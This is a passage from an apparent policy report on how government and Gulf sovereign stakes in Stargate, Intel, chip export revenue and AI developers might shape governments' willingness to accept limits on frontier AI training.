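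### Progress by late 2026

Presidential support did not protect the project from ordinary commercial trouble. In March 2026, The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reported that the two companies had dropped a plan to enlarge the Abilene site from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts. Talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle called the coverage false and said the campus was on schedule. Both accounts can be true, because Oracle was defending the existing campus and the reports concerned an extension next to it. A separate agreement for 4.5 gigawatts at other locations was still going ahead.

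Abilene had eight buildings at that point, two of them in operation. At the launch, Ellison had said that ten were under construction and that the site would eventually have twenty.

Oracle's financing looked firmer after 20 November 2026, when the company announced that it had all the money it needed to carry out its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The money came from share and bond sales and supplier credit. This is Oracle's own assessment, but it suggests that the funds came from private investors.

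| Site | Planned capacity | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two of eight buildings running in March 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Other Oracle sites, including one near Detroit | 4.5 GW | Agreement on track in March 2026 | The Business Times |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | OpenAI signed a lease in January 2026 | Power Magazine |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW | First 0.8 GW due in 2028, construction until 2032 | OpenAI |

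More than half of this capacity is in Ohio, where the government has contributed most and the project still needs permits, environmental reviews and financing. The gas plant may also take longer than its sponsors hope. The regional grid operator told Power Magazine that it had not known about the plant before the administration announced it, and that new projects usually face one to two years of study before they can connect.

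### What the government could lose

The US government's stake in Stargate is mainly political. It has no capital in the data centres, apart from whatever its land and officials' time are worth, but it has promised voters jobs and growth. Trump spoke of more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". For the Ohio site alone, the Department of Energy expects more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years and more than 2,000 permanent ones, while OpenAI puts the figures at 35,000 and 2,500. By either estimate, most of the jobs end when construction does. A construction ban would therefore eliminate far more jobs than a training cap that allowed building to continue.

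The government would also lose tax revenue, and it might have to pay for the faster clean-up itself or return to a slower one. It owns no share of the data centres, so in the rule from the previous section sV is zero for them, but the lost taxes still count. Any income from the gas plant would be a separate loss.

Political credit also doesn't last as long as a shareholding. Trump's term ends in January 2029, when the Ohio campus will be at most partly open. His successor would inherit the lease and the construction jobs, but could blame Trump if the project went badly. Shares would remain on the government's books whoever was president. Local interests may last longer than political credit, because Ohio's politicians will want construction to continue whichever party holds the White House.

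### Has sponsorship affected policy on limits?

The strictest limits now under discussion would ban the kind of AI that Stargate's founders said they were building towards. At the launch, Son told Trump that AGI was coming very soon and that superintelligence would follow, and Altman said he was glad that AGI would be built in America. Nobody on stage suggested limiting AGI or superintelligence. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described using federal land in Ohio as a way to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race".

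These statements show that the government has tied its reputation to rapid development, but not that Stargate made it less willing to accept limits. Biden had opened federal land to data centres before the launch, which suggests that Washington would have helped the industry without Stargate. Because Trump endorsed Stargate on his first full day back in office, there is almost no earlier period of this presidency to compare with his later rejection of calls to slow AI.

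The Ohio lease offers a better comparison because it came more than a year into the president's term. If the Energy Department began to oppose construction bans after March 2026 but did not change its view of training caps, the lease would be a plausible cause. Internal papers showing that officials rejected a limit because it threatened the site would be stronger evidence. The official statements about the launch and the Ohio project contain neither kind of evidence.

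The government's treatment of individual companies might also show whether the president's sponsorship of Stargate protects OpenAI. In June 2026, the government forced two models out of public use, both developed by Anthropic, which is not one of Stargate's founding partners. An equally disruptive order against OpenAI would suggest that sponsorship offers little protection. If the government repeatedly restricted OpenAI's competitors but spared OpenAI for similar conduct, it would be more likely that sponsorship had led to favouritism towards that company. This would not show whether the government would refuse a limit that applied to every developer.

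## What does the US government own in Intel and other AI suppliers?

The US government has been the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel since August 2025, though it owns no shares in Stargate's data centres. Intel missed most of the AI boom and lost its lead to Nvidia. It still sells processors for AI servers, and it is the only company that develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips (the kind that do calculations) in the United States.

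### How grants became shares

The money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided about $52 billion for American chipmaking. Under President Biden, the government had awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for factories, payable as the company reached milestones such as finishing a building. It had awarded another $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. By August 2025 Intel had received only $2.2 billion.

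On 22 August 2025, Intel and the Commerce Department agreed to turn the unpaid grants into a purchase of shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about the agreement, gives the terms:

1. Commerce pays the remaining $5.695 billion of factory money early and receives 274.6 million new shares, at $20.74 each.
2. Intel places another 158.7 million shares in escrow, where they wait until Commerce has paid for them. Commerce receives them at $20 each as it pays out the Secure Enclave money.
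3. Commerce also receives a warrant for 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips, falls below 51%. The warrant expires after five years.

The first two steps add up to $8.87 billion for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 a share. This was a good price, because four days earlier the Japanese group SoftBank had agreed to pay $23 a share for 87 million shares, a total of $2 billion, according to a filing by Intel (2025).

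The 9.9% figure includes shares the government may never receive. According to *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), Intel released about 24 million shares from escrow in the nine months to 26 September 2026. If Intel's eligibility for Secure Enclave money ends before Commerce has paid in full, Commerce gets half of the remaining shares for free and the other half are cancelled.

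The warrant is mainly meant to deter Intel from selling its factories. At Intel's closing price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, using it would let the government buy $15 billion of shares for $4.8 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This gives them a reason to oppose a sale.

### What the government gave up

In exchange for shares, Commerce dropped most of the conditions on its grants. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), listed the changes when the deal closed on 27 August. Intel no longer had to meet the project milestones, follow workforce rules beyond what the law requires, or share cash from unusually profitable projects. The government also gave up its right to claw back the $2.2 billion it had already paid. Some restrictions remained, including limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries and on spending the money on dividends. Intel could still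 have to repay some or all of the awards if it broke these restrictions.

The shares give the government little formal power. Under the terms Intel announced, it has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters, such as proposals that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. It could not sell any shares for a year, and it may now sell them only through public offerings that a group of banks markets widely.

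A senator's letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), complained that Intel had received the money with "no meaningful strings attached". The letter overlooks the restrictions that survive, but its general point is fair. When the government was making grants, it could withhold money until Intel built something. Now that it is a shareholder, it has less contractual control over what Intel does and more to lose if the company's value falls.

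### How Intel came to agree

On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. They met at the White House four days later, and Trump praised Tan afterwards. Trump told reporters that he had asked Tan for 10% of the company at a recent White House meeting and that Tan had agreed (GBH, 2025).

Intel appears to have had little choice. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers in which a Commerce lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to mistake the proposal for a negotiation. The board also heard that refusal would have consequences, and that it should consider what a friendly administration could do for Intel, "including with customers".

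These papers became public through a lawsuit. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) sues Intel's directors and the Commerce Department on Intel's behalf and seeks to undo the deal. He argues that the directors gave away a valuable stake to obtain money Intel had already won, and that Commerce had no authority to demand the stake. Intel's lawyers reply that the directors improved the terms and got the money sooner. Kasanmascheff reports that Commerce says the law lets its secretary decide what a company must do or give in return for an award. In May 2026, the defendants asked a federal court to dismiss the case.

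Intel warned investors in an August 2025 filing that a court or Congress might find the deal unauthorised. It also warned that Commerce could change the terms without Intel's consent to comply with future federal law, and that government ownership might deter potential partners. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned that having a state shareholder might subject it to other countries' subsidy rules. None of the risks it listed concerned limits on AI.

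### What the Intel holding is worth

The holding has been worth between three and seven times its purchase price since spring 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) valued it at four times the purchase price in April, after Intel forecast stronger sales. The shares peaked at the end of June. They fell almost 29% on 30 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026). The latest figure comes from a Los Angeles Times column critical of the deal, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

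| Date | Value of 433.3 million shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | $8.9 billion (agreed price) | Intel |
| 24 April 2026 | About $36 billion | Bloomberg Government |
| 30 June 2026 | $61.7 billion | Los Angeles Times |
| July 2026 | $42 billion | Fortune |
| 30 October 2026 | About $28.5 billion | The Vanguard USA |
| 1 December 2026 | $27.1 billion | Los Angeles Times |

All these values include the shares in escrow. The shares issued at closing and the 24 million released in 2026 were alone worth about $18.7 billion on 1 December. Any shares released before the end of 2025 would raise that figure.

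The October fall came after Intel forecast weak sales because expensive memory chips were holding back demand for personal computers. It had little to do with AI policy. Intel's data centre and AI business was growing quickly, but it brought in only $7.3 billion of the company's $16.5 billion in revenue that quarter. A limit on frontier AI would therefore threaten only part of Intel's business. If a limit cut Intel's share price by 20%, the government would lose about $5.4 billion on paper, less than half of what it lost on 30 October.

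### The rest of the portfolio

By early December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato, a free-market think tank that opposes the policy, had counted 31 deals in August. Most of the companies have little to do with AI. The closest to AI after Intel is GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, which in 2026 announced an agreement giving the Commerce Department about 2%. The government also has a stake in xLight, a private company developing lasers for chipmaking.

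Estimates of the government's investment depend on when and how researchers counted. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in February 2026 that the government had committed about $10 billion in exchange for shares, most of it to Intel. In July, Fortune reported $26.7 billion across 30 deals, matching the total in CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, which counts announced investments. The Commerce Department made 17 of those deals.

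The legal basis for most of the holdings is uncertain. Asianet Newsable, relaying Fortune's investigation, names four agencies that own stakes, of which only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to hold shares. By contrast, Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescue and set up a special inspector general to oversee it. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) describes a Republican bill that would put the current practice into law. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Cato expects them to investigate the stakes.

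Nobody keeps a single list of the government's holdings. Each agency reports its own differently, and Fortune notes that private companies such as xLight file nothing with the securities regulator. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as a single payment and do little to track what it later earns. No federal budget document showed the rise in the Intel holding from $8.9 billion to $42 billion. This makes the holdings hard to oversee, but it also means the federal budget doesn't yet rely on Intel's share price, so a fall in the price would not force spending cuts.

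President Trump also has a personal financial interest in Intel and Nvidia, and selling the government's shares would not remove that conflict. Accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, and he holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says others manage his investments, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

### A share of chip sales to China

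In August 2025 the government announced that it would take 15% of some of Nvidia's AI chip sales to China. AMD accepted the same rate, and both companies got export licences in return, as Shapiro notes in *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy*. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for a 25% cut. Other American chipmakers could seek the same terms, according to Albergotti's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025).

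The government cleared shipments of H200 chips to China in January 2026, but Nvidia had not sold any there by mid-May, according to Semafor's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China*. Chinese technology companies were increasingly using domestic chips. It is unclear how much, if anything, the earlier 15% arrangement raised.

Under a revenue share, the government earns more with every chip sold, whether or not the seller makes a profit. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, it would collect $6.6 billion if all 880,000 chips that officials had approved for Chinese buyers shipped at the 25% rate. Each further licence for 100,000 chips would bring in another $750 million. With the move from 15% to 25%, the government also earns a higher percentage on the more powerful chip.

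This incentive matters for limits on frontier AI because export controls are one of the few tools Washington already has for restricting compute abroad. If officials come to rely on licence income, tightening the controls will cost the government money, as would a treaty capping the number of chips each country could hold. But the 25% charge may also discourage sales by making American chips more expensive, and a government that only wanted to maximise sales would not have imposed it.

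### Proposed stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

Intel and GlobalFoundries make chips. The government owns no part of the companies that develop frontier models, although several proposals would give it a stake. Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in 2025, according to reporting that Thubron summarises. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper calling for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth that AI produces. The fund could invest in AI developers and other businesses that use AI. A training cap would hurt it less than a fund that held only developers, because businesses that use AI could carry on with existing models.

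In June, Trump said that "pieces" of AI companies might go to the American public. The reported talks were about companies handing over shares voluntarily, rather than the government buying them on the market. Intel's board papers are a reason for caution about how voluntary such transfers would be, since the government can also restrict what AI developers sell.

The reported offer of 5% of OpenAI followed in July. Altman had also been speaking to Senator Sanders, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The same article cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake. That statement came shortly after the Commerce Department imposed and then lifted export controls on two Anthropic models. The stated reason for the controls was weak safeguards, and no published evidence links them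 to the lack of equity talks. Even so, a company might conclude from the two cases that offering shares leads to better treatment.

The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* relays a December 2026 report that Trump had privately raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia, but not with the company. In a television interview on 23 November, he said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. It is unclear how the government would pay for one, because Nvidia has no unpaid CHIPS Act grants to convert.

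Washington has other influence over Nvidia. The company reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the day of that interview, less than two weeks after forcing him out. Nvidia said senior officials had reassured its board that he posed no national security risk, and Trump claimed to have persuaded the directors.

| Holding or proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intel, up to 9.9% | Done in August 2025, with some shares still in escrow |
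| GlobalFoundries, about 2% | Agreement announced in 2026 |
| 25% of H200 sales to China | Terms set, but no sales by mid-May 2026 |
| Public Wealth Fund | Proposed by OpenAI in April 2026 |
| OpenAI, 5% | Offer reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, size unstated | Trump told *TIME* he "might" take stakes |
| Anthropic | No talks by early July 2026, according to one unnamed source |
| Nvidia, size unstated | Interest reported in December 2026 |

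The 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth nearly $43 billion, more than the whole Intel stake is worth now. Its value would also be much more sensitive to a training cap, because OpenAI's investors are paying for future models. Nvidia's value would be sensitive too, because frontier developers are among its most important customers.

### The case for the stakes

The administration argues that taxpayers should share in the success of companies they support, as Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, told CNBC, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Intel deal supports his argument on the figures so far, because the government had already awarded the $8.9 billion as grants and would probably have spent much of it anyway without receiving shares.

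The gain is unrealized, and the comparison leaves out what the government gave up. Under the original grants, Intel would have had to meet milestones and share cash from very profitable projects with the government. Cato Institute's *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026) argues that the share price does not vindicate the purchase. Cato also objects more broadly that a government with a financial interest in one company can no longer be neutral toward that company's competitors.

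Supporters also argue that the stakes secure supplies. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea, and China restricted exports of rare earths twice in 2025. In The Business Times' *How US state capital is reshaping strategic supply chains*, an investor argues that government ownership makes it harder for Intel to give up manufacturing and encourages private investors to follow. He cites SoftBank's $2 billion investment as an example, but SoftBank signed before the government did. SoftBank may have anticipated the government's stake, since news of a possible deal was already circulating that week. MP Materials is a better example because it secured $1 billion from two banks for a new magnet factory after the Pentagon bought shares and promised to buy the factory's output.

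These two aims could lead to different positions on limits. A government that wants a secure supply of chips could accept a training cap as long as the factories kept making chips for phones, cars and weapons, but one that wants a high return would worry about anything that lowered the share price.

### Has ownership changed how Washington treats Intel and its rivals?

The government's clearest favour to Intel was removing the grant conditions, which was part of the deal. Trump stopped attacking Tan before anyone signed the deal, so ownership cannot explain that change, although the prospect of a stake might. In October 2026 Intel received a one-year federal waiver to use robot vehicles in its factories, but nothing suggests that the government's shares were the reason.

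The board papers suggested that the government might help Intel with customers. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on chips. Hassett said he knew of no government role in that deal, and no published document contradicts him.

Intel has deferred more to the government than the contract requires. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan, Intel's chief executive, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026. Lutnick approved, although the government did not take part in the sale and its percentage stake would shrink. If the report is right, the government has informal influence over Intel beyond what its shares give it, and used that influence to let Intel raise money for expansion, including a delayed factory in Ohio.

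There is little sign that the government has held back Intel's competitors. Less than four months after buying into Intel, it agreed to let Nvidia sell better chips to China and offered AMD the same terms. The revenue share gave it a reason to do so, but a government trying to protect Intel probably would not have opened a large market to its two main rivals. Government ownership could even hurt Intel. Shapiro reports a lawyer's concern that the Patent Office might treat Intel as government-controlled, which could make it harder for Intel to challenge other companies' patents there.

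The swings in Intel's share price offer a rough test of whether the holding affects policy on AI limits. The stake lost about a third of its value between the end of June and late July 2026. If its value had been a major obstacle to limits, the fall should have made Washington more open to them. In September the government signed the voluntary White House accord and agreed to the incident channel with China, but neither restricts development. This is weak evidence that the stake's value was not a major obstacle, because the remaining shares were still worth far more than the government had paid, and much else happened that summer.

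Investors seem to expect government ownership to help a company. Nvidia's shares rose more than 3% before the market opened on 1 December, the day of the report that Trump was interested in a stake. The shares were already recovering from Huang's removal, so the report may not explain all of the rise. But if shareholders had expected a government owner to slow Nvidia down, the news should have lowered the price.

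## What have the Gulf states bought, and on what terms?

Unlike the US government, Gulf state funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Elon Musk merged into his rocket company, SpaceX. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are also building large data centres at home that depend on American chips.

### Who controls the money

Most of the UAE's money for AI developers goes through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, launched MGX in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs MGX and controls G42. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs second 2026 meeting of Board of Directors* (2026), a notice from the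 state news agency WAM.

| Investor | Who controls it | Known AI holdings |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoon is chairman; G42 and Mubadala are its backers | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Aligned Data Centers |
| G42 (UAE) | Sheikh Tahnoon | Data centres in Abu Dhabi, including Stargate UAE |
| Mubadala (UAE) | Abu Dhabi's government | Its interest in MGX |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | xAI, Saudi data centres |
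| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar's government | Anthropic, xAI |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Kuwait's government | Reportedly SpaceX, and xAI through it |

The evidence on Kuwait is thin. 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese article about MGX, links to a June 2026 report that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds had put billions of dollars into SpaceX's stock market launch.

Accounts of Humain's ownership also differ. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) names PIF as the owner, while a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), reports that the national oil company, Aramco, holds a 49% stake. Both could be right if PIF holds the other 51%, and the Saudi state would control Humain either way.

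Tahnoon's several jobs create the kind of conflict of interest that Thailand avoided in tobacco by separating the regulator from the state company. If Emirati officials came to see frontier AI as a security threat, Tahnoon would be responsible both for that judgement, as an adviser, and for investments that a limit would hurt. He could probably halt work at G42 faster than most governments could halt work at a private company, but he has no such power over the American developers.

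### Shares in American developers and data centres

MGX joined four very large funding rounds in the first five months of 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* lists them: $20 billion for xAI in January, $30 billion for Anthropic in February, $122 billion for OpenAI in March and $65 billion for Anthropic in May. MGX co-led the February and March rounds. These figures are totals for all investors, so they don't show how much MGX invested.

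Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, according to Semafor, but later changed its mind. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts MGX's unrealised gain at roughly $20 billion.

MGX's holding must be worth more than that gain, but it is probably below 5% of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon and Alphabet were the only large shareholders Anthropic disclosed, and that the company did not individually name investors with less than 5%. At the top of the offer range, which valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If a training cap halved the share price, MGX and its investors would therefore lose between $10 billion and $35 billion on paper.

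Abu Dhabi might not bear the whole loss from a limit on frontier AI, because the $49 billion fund that MGX closed in July 2026 includes money from investors in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America. A limit would still hurt several of MGX's investments at once. Backing three rival developers protects MGX if one of them falls behind, but not if a treaty stops all three from training larger models.

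MGX's shares in Anthropic give it little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a structure in which an entity called Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the votes and a trust can appoint most of the board. MGX could not order Anthropic to pause, or to continue if its managers wanted to pause.

MGX also owns part of Aligned Data Centers, an American company. In October 2025, MGX joined BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group of data-centre investors, in a deal worth about $40 billion to buy the company, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that the buyers have completed the purchase and added another $5 billion. MGX is also working with Nvidia and French companies on a large campus in France.

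### Stargate UAE

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes two projects near Abu Dhabi that news reports often confuse. The UAE-US AI Campus is the master plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

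The same confusion affects the cost. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives more than $30 billion as the cost of all 5 gigawatts, while *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters figure is more plausible, since $30 billion for 5 gigawatts would be only $6 billion per gigawatt, including chips. The estimate had risen by half from about $20 billion in spring 2025.

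The first 200 megawatts consist of two buildings of 100 megawatts each. In August 2026, an executive at the builder, Khazna Data Centers, said the company was on track to hand over capacity to customers that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Some officials promised a larger first phase of 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In late October, The National reported that the 200 megawatts were still expected and that it was unclear how far work had progressed.

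200 megawatts would power roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, at about a kilowatt each. The full gigawatt would power a million, more than the largest data centre in Epoch AI's series had in March 2026. Used only for one training run, those million would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about a month.

The state is also exposed through the electricity supply. The National calculates that Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025. State-backed companies are building a $980 million gas plant specifically for data centres, and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will supply a gigawatt around the clock. If a limit on frontier AI left the campus unfinished, homes and factories could use some of this power, but the gas plant would lose the customers it was built for.

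### What the war with Iran changed

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes that began in February. Khazna's existing data centres kept running, and its executive said construction continued with no delivery delays. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

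By September, Emirati officials were redesigning the campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites across the country, some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

The redesign may change how much the UAE would lose from a training cap. The National notes that large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Smaller sites can still run finished models for customers, so a dispersed campus would suit the work a training cap would still allow. It would also be harder to inspect, especially if some buildings were inside mountains alongside military data.

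### Humain's contracts

Humain has announced far more capacity than it has contracts to fill. It aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. According to the Particle.news summary *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, Humain has said its projects will use about 600,000 Nvidia chips and has named xAI as the first customer of a roughly 500-megawatt data centre.

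The agreements of late 2026 are smaller. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) describes an expanded agreement with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, which is less than 3% of the capacity Humain wants by 2030. The first 14 megawatts arrive in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest from mid-2027, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American client.

Humain's first international anchor customer is Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing. Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, from late 2027. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus there. DataVolt will own and operate the site.

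In November 2026 Humain signed deals to borrow up to $667 million from Infra, the state's infrastructure fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

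The Saudi state backs both the lender and the borrower, so it would bear the loss if Humain could not repay. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on money from shareholders, and the company is seeking $2.5 billion for a domestic data centre fund. If private investors supplied that money, they would share the loss from a limit on frontier AI, but would also have their own reason to lobby against one.

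### Chip licences in return for investment

The bargain between Washington and the Gulf began with President Trump's visit in May 2025. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology. MGX was already a founding investor in the American Stargate venture.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The UAE's ambassador to Washington linked the decision to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Soliman calls the approach "compute diplomacy"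 in a memo for the Middle East Institute (2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*).

The UAE received much better terms in July 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the country's government and approved companies, including G42, no longer need licences for AI chips. American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, don't need them either. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, no other Middle Eastern state has this status, so Saudi Arabia still depends on individual approvals.

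The terms went beyond money. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE carried out dozens of air strikes against Iran. It also reports that in January 2025 Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

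### How each side can hold up the other

Once one party to a deal has spent money it cannot recover, the other can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre will be worth $35 billion once running, and that the building and power supply cost $10 billion and the chips $20 billion. Before construction, the owner would make concessions worth at most $5 billion to get an export licence, since larger ones would wipe out the profit. After spending $10 billion on a building that is useless without chips, the owner would concede up to $15 billion for the same licence.

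Washington can put this pressure on the Gulf repeatedly, because data centres need new chips as old ones become outdated. G42's freedom to buy chips lasts for at least nine months from July 2026, so it could end as early as April 2027. The order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that Washington can also apply export controls to the models themselves, so a Gulf data centre with all the chips it needs could still lose access to the models its customers want.

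The UAE's influence comes mainly from money it has not yet spent. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), Al Otaiba says the country has committed $1.4 trillion to the United States over the next decade. Most of this counts as announced, in the sense used earlier for public money, and the UAE could slow the investment if Washington withheld chips. But American developers can also raise money elsewhere. Anthropic's listing and a related private sale would raise $90 billion at the top of the listing's price range, almost twice the size of MGX's new fund.

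The UAE could also sell what it already owns. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's third board meeting of 2026* (2026) mentions plans to "potentially monetise" some holdings and return money to investors. Now that Anthropic is listed, MGX has a public market for its stake. A large sale could push the price down, but MGX would get less for its remaining shares.

### What a limit would do to these assets

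If a cap restricted OpenAI and Anthropic, the UAE's main direct loss would be the fall in the value of MGX's shares in them. That loss could be large for MGX but modest for the country, since even a $35 billion loss would be about 3.5% of the $1 trillion that Al Otaiba says the UAE has already invested in the United States.

The domestic data centres are less exposed to a training cap. Al Otaiba has said the Abu Dhabi campus could serve about half the world's population. That would mostly mean running already trained models, although demand might grow more slowly if developers stopped releasing better ones.

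A limit on the number or speed of chips at one site would do more damage. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have about twice the hardware that the looser of the two speed limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison allows. A ban on new data centres would leave Humain with power lines for a gigawatt but few data centres to use them.

A treaty capping AI training could benefit the Gulf states if it bound only the United States and China. Developers might want to move training to a country outside the treaty, and data centres that already had chips would become more valuable. The United States could prevent this by exporting chips only to countries that complied with the cap. Gulf governments would find it hard to refuse, so their position on a cap may depend more on US decisions than on the value of their shares.

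### What Gulf governments have said about AI limits

In 2023, the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not restrict its development. Emirati statements in 2026 mostly concern security and investment. In May, Al Otaiba described new regulatory frameworks with the United States for the secure and transparent deployment of advanced technology. Such rules can determine who gets chips without limiting the size of a training run. When MGX announced its latest investment in Anthropic, it praised both the company's safety research and its expansion of compute. None of these statements commits a government to supporting or opposing a compute cap.

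The security conditions on the 2025 chip licences are better evidence than the speeches of whether the Gulf states would accept limits on frontier AI. G42 and Humain agreed to report to a foreign government on hardware in their own countries, and a compute cap would need similar reporting. But they accepted these conditions to get more chips, and may not accept similar ones in an agreement that gave them fewer.

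The UAE was also enthusiastic about AI before it held stakes in the developers. It appointed an AI minister in 2017, seven years before MGX existed. If it opposed a cap now, its shares would be at most part of the reason.

### Are they seeking returns or replacing oil?

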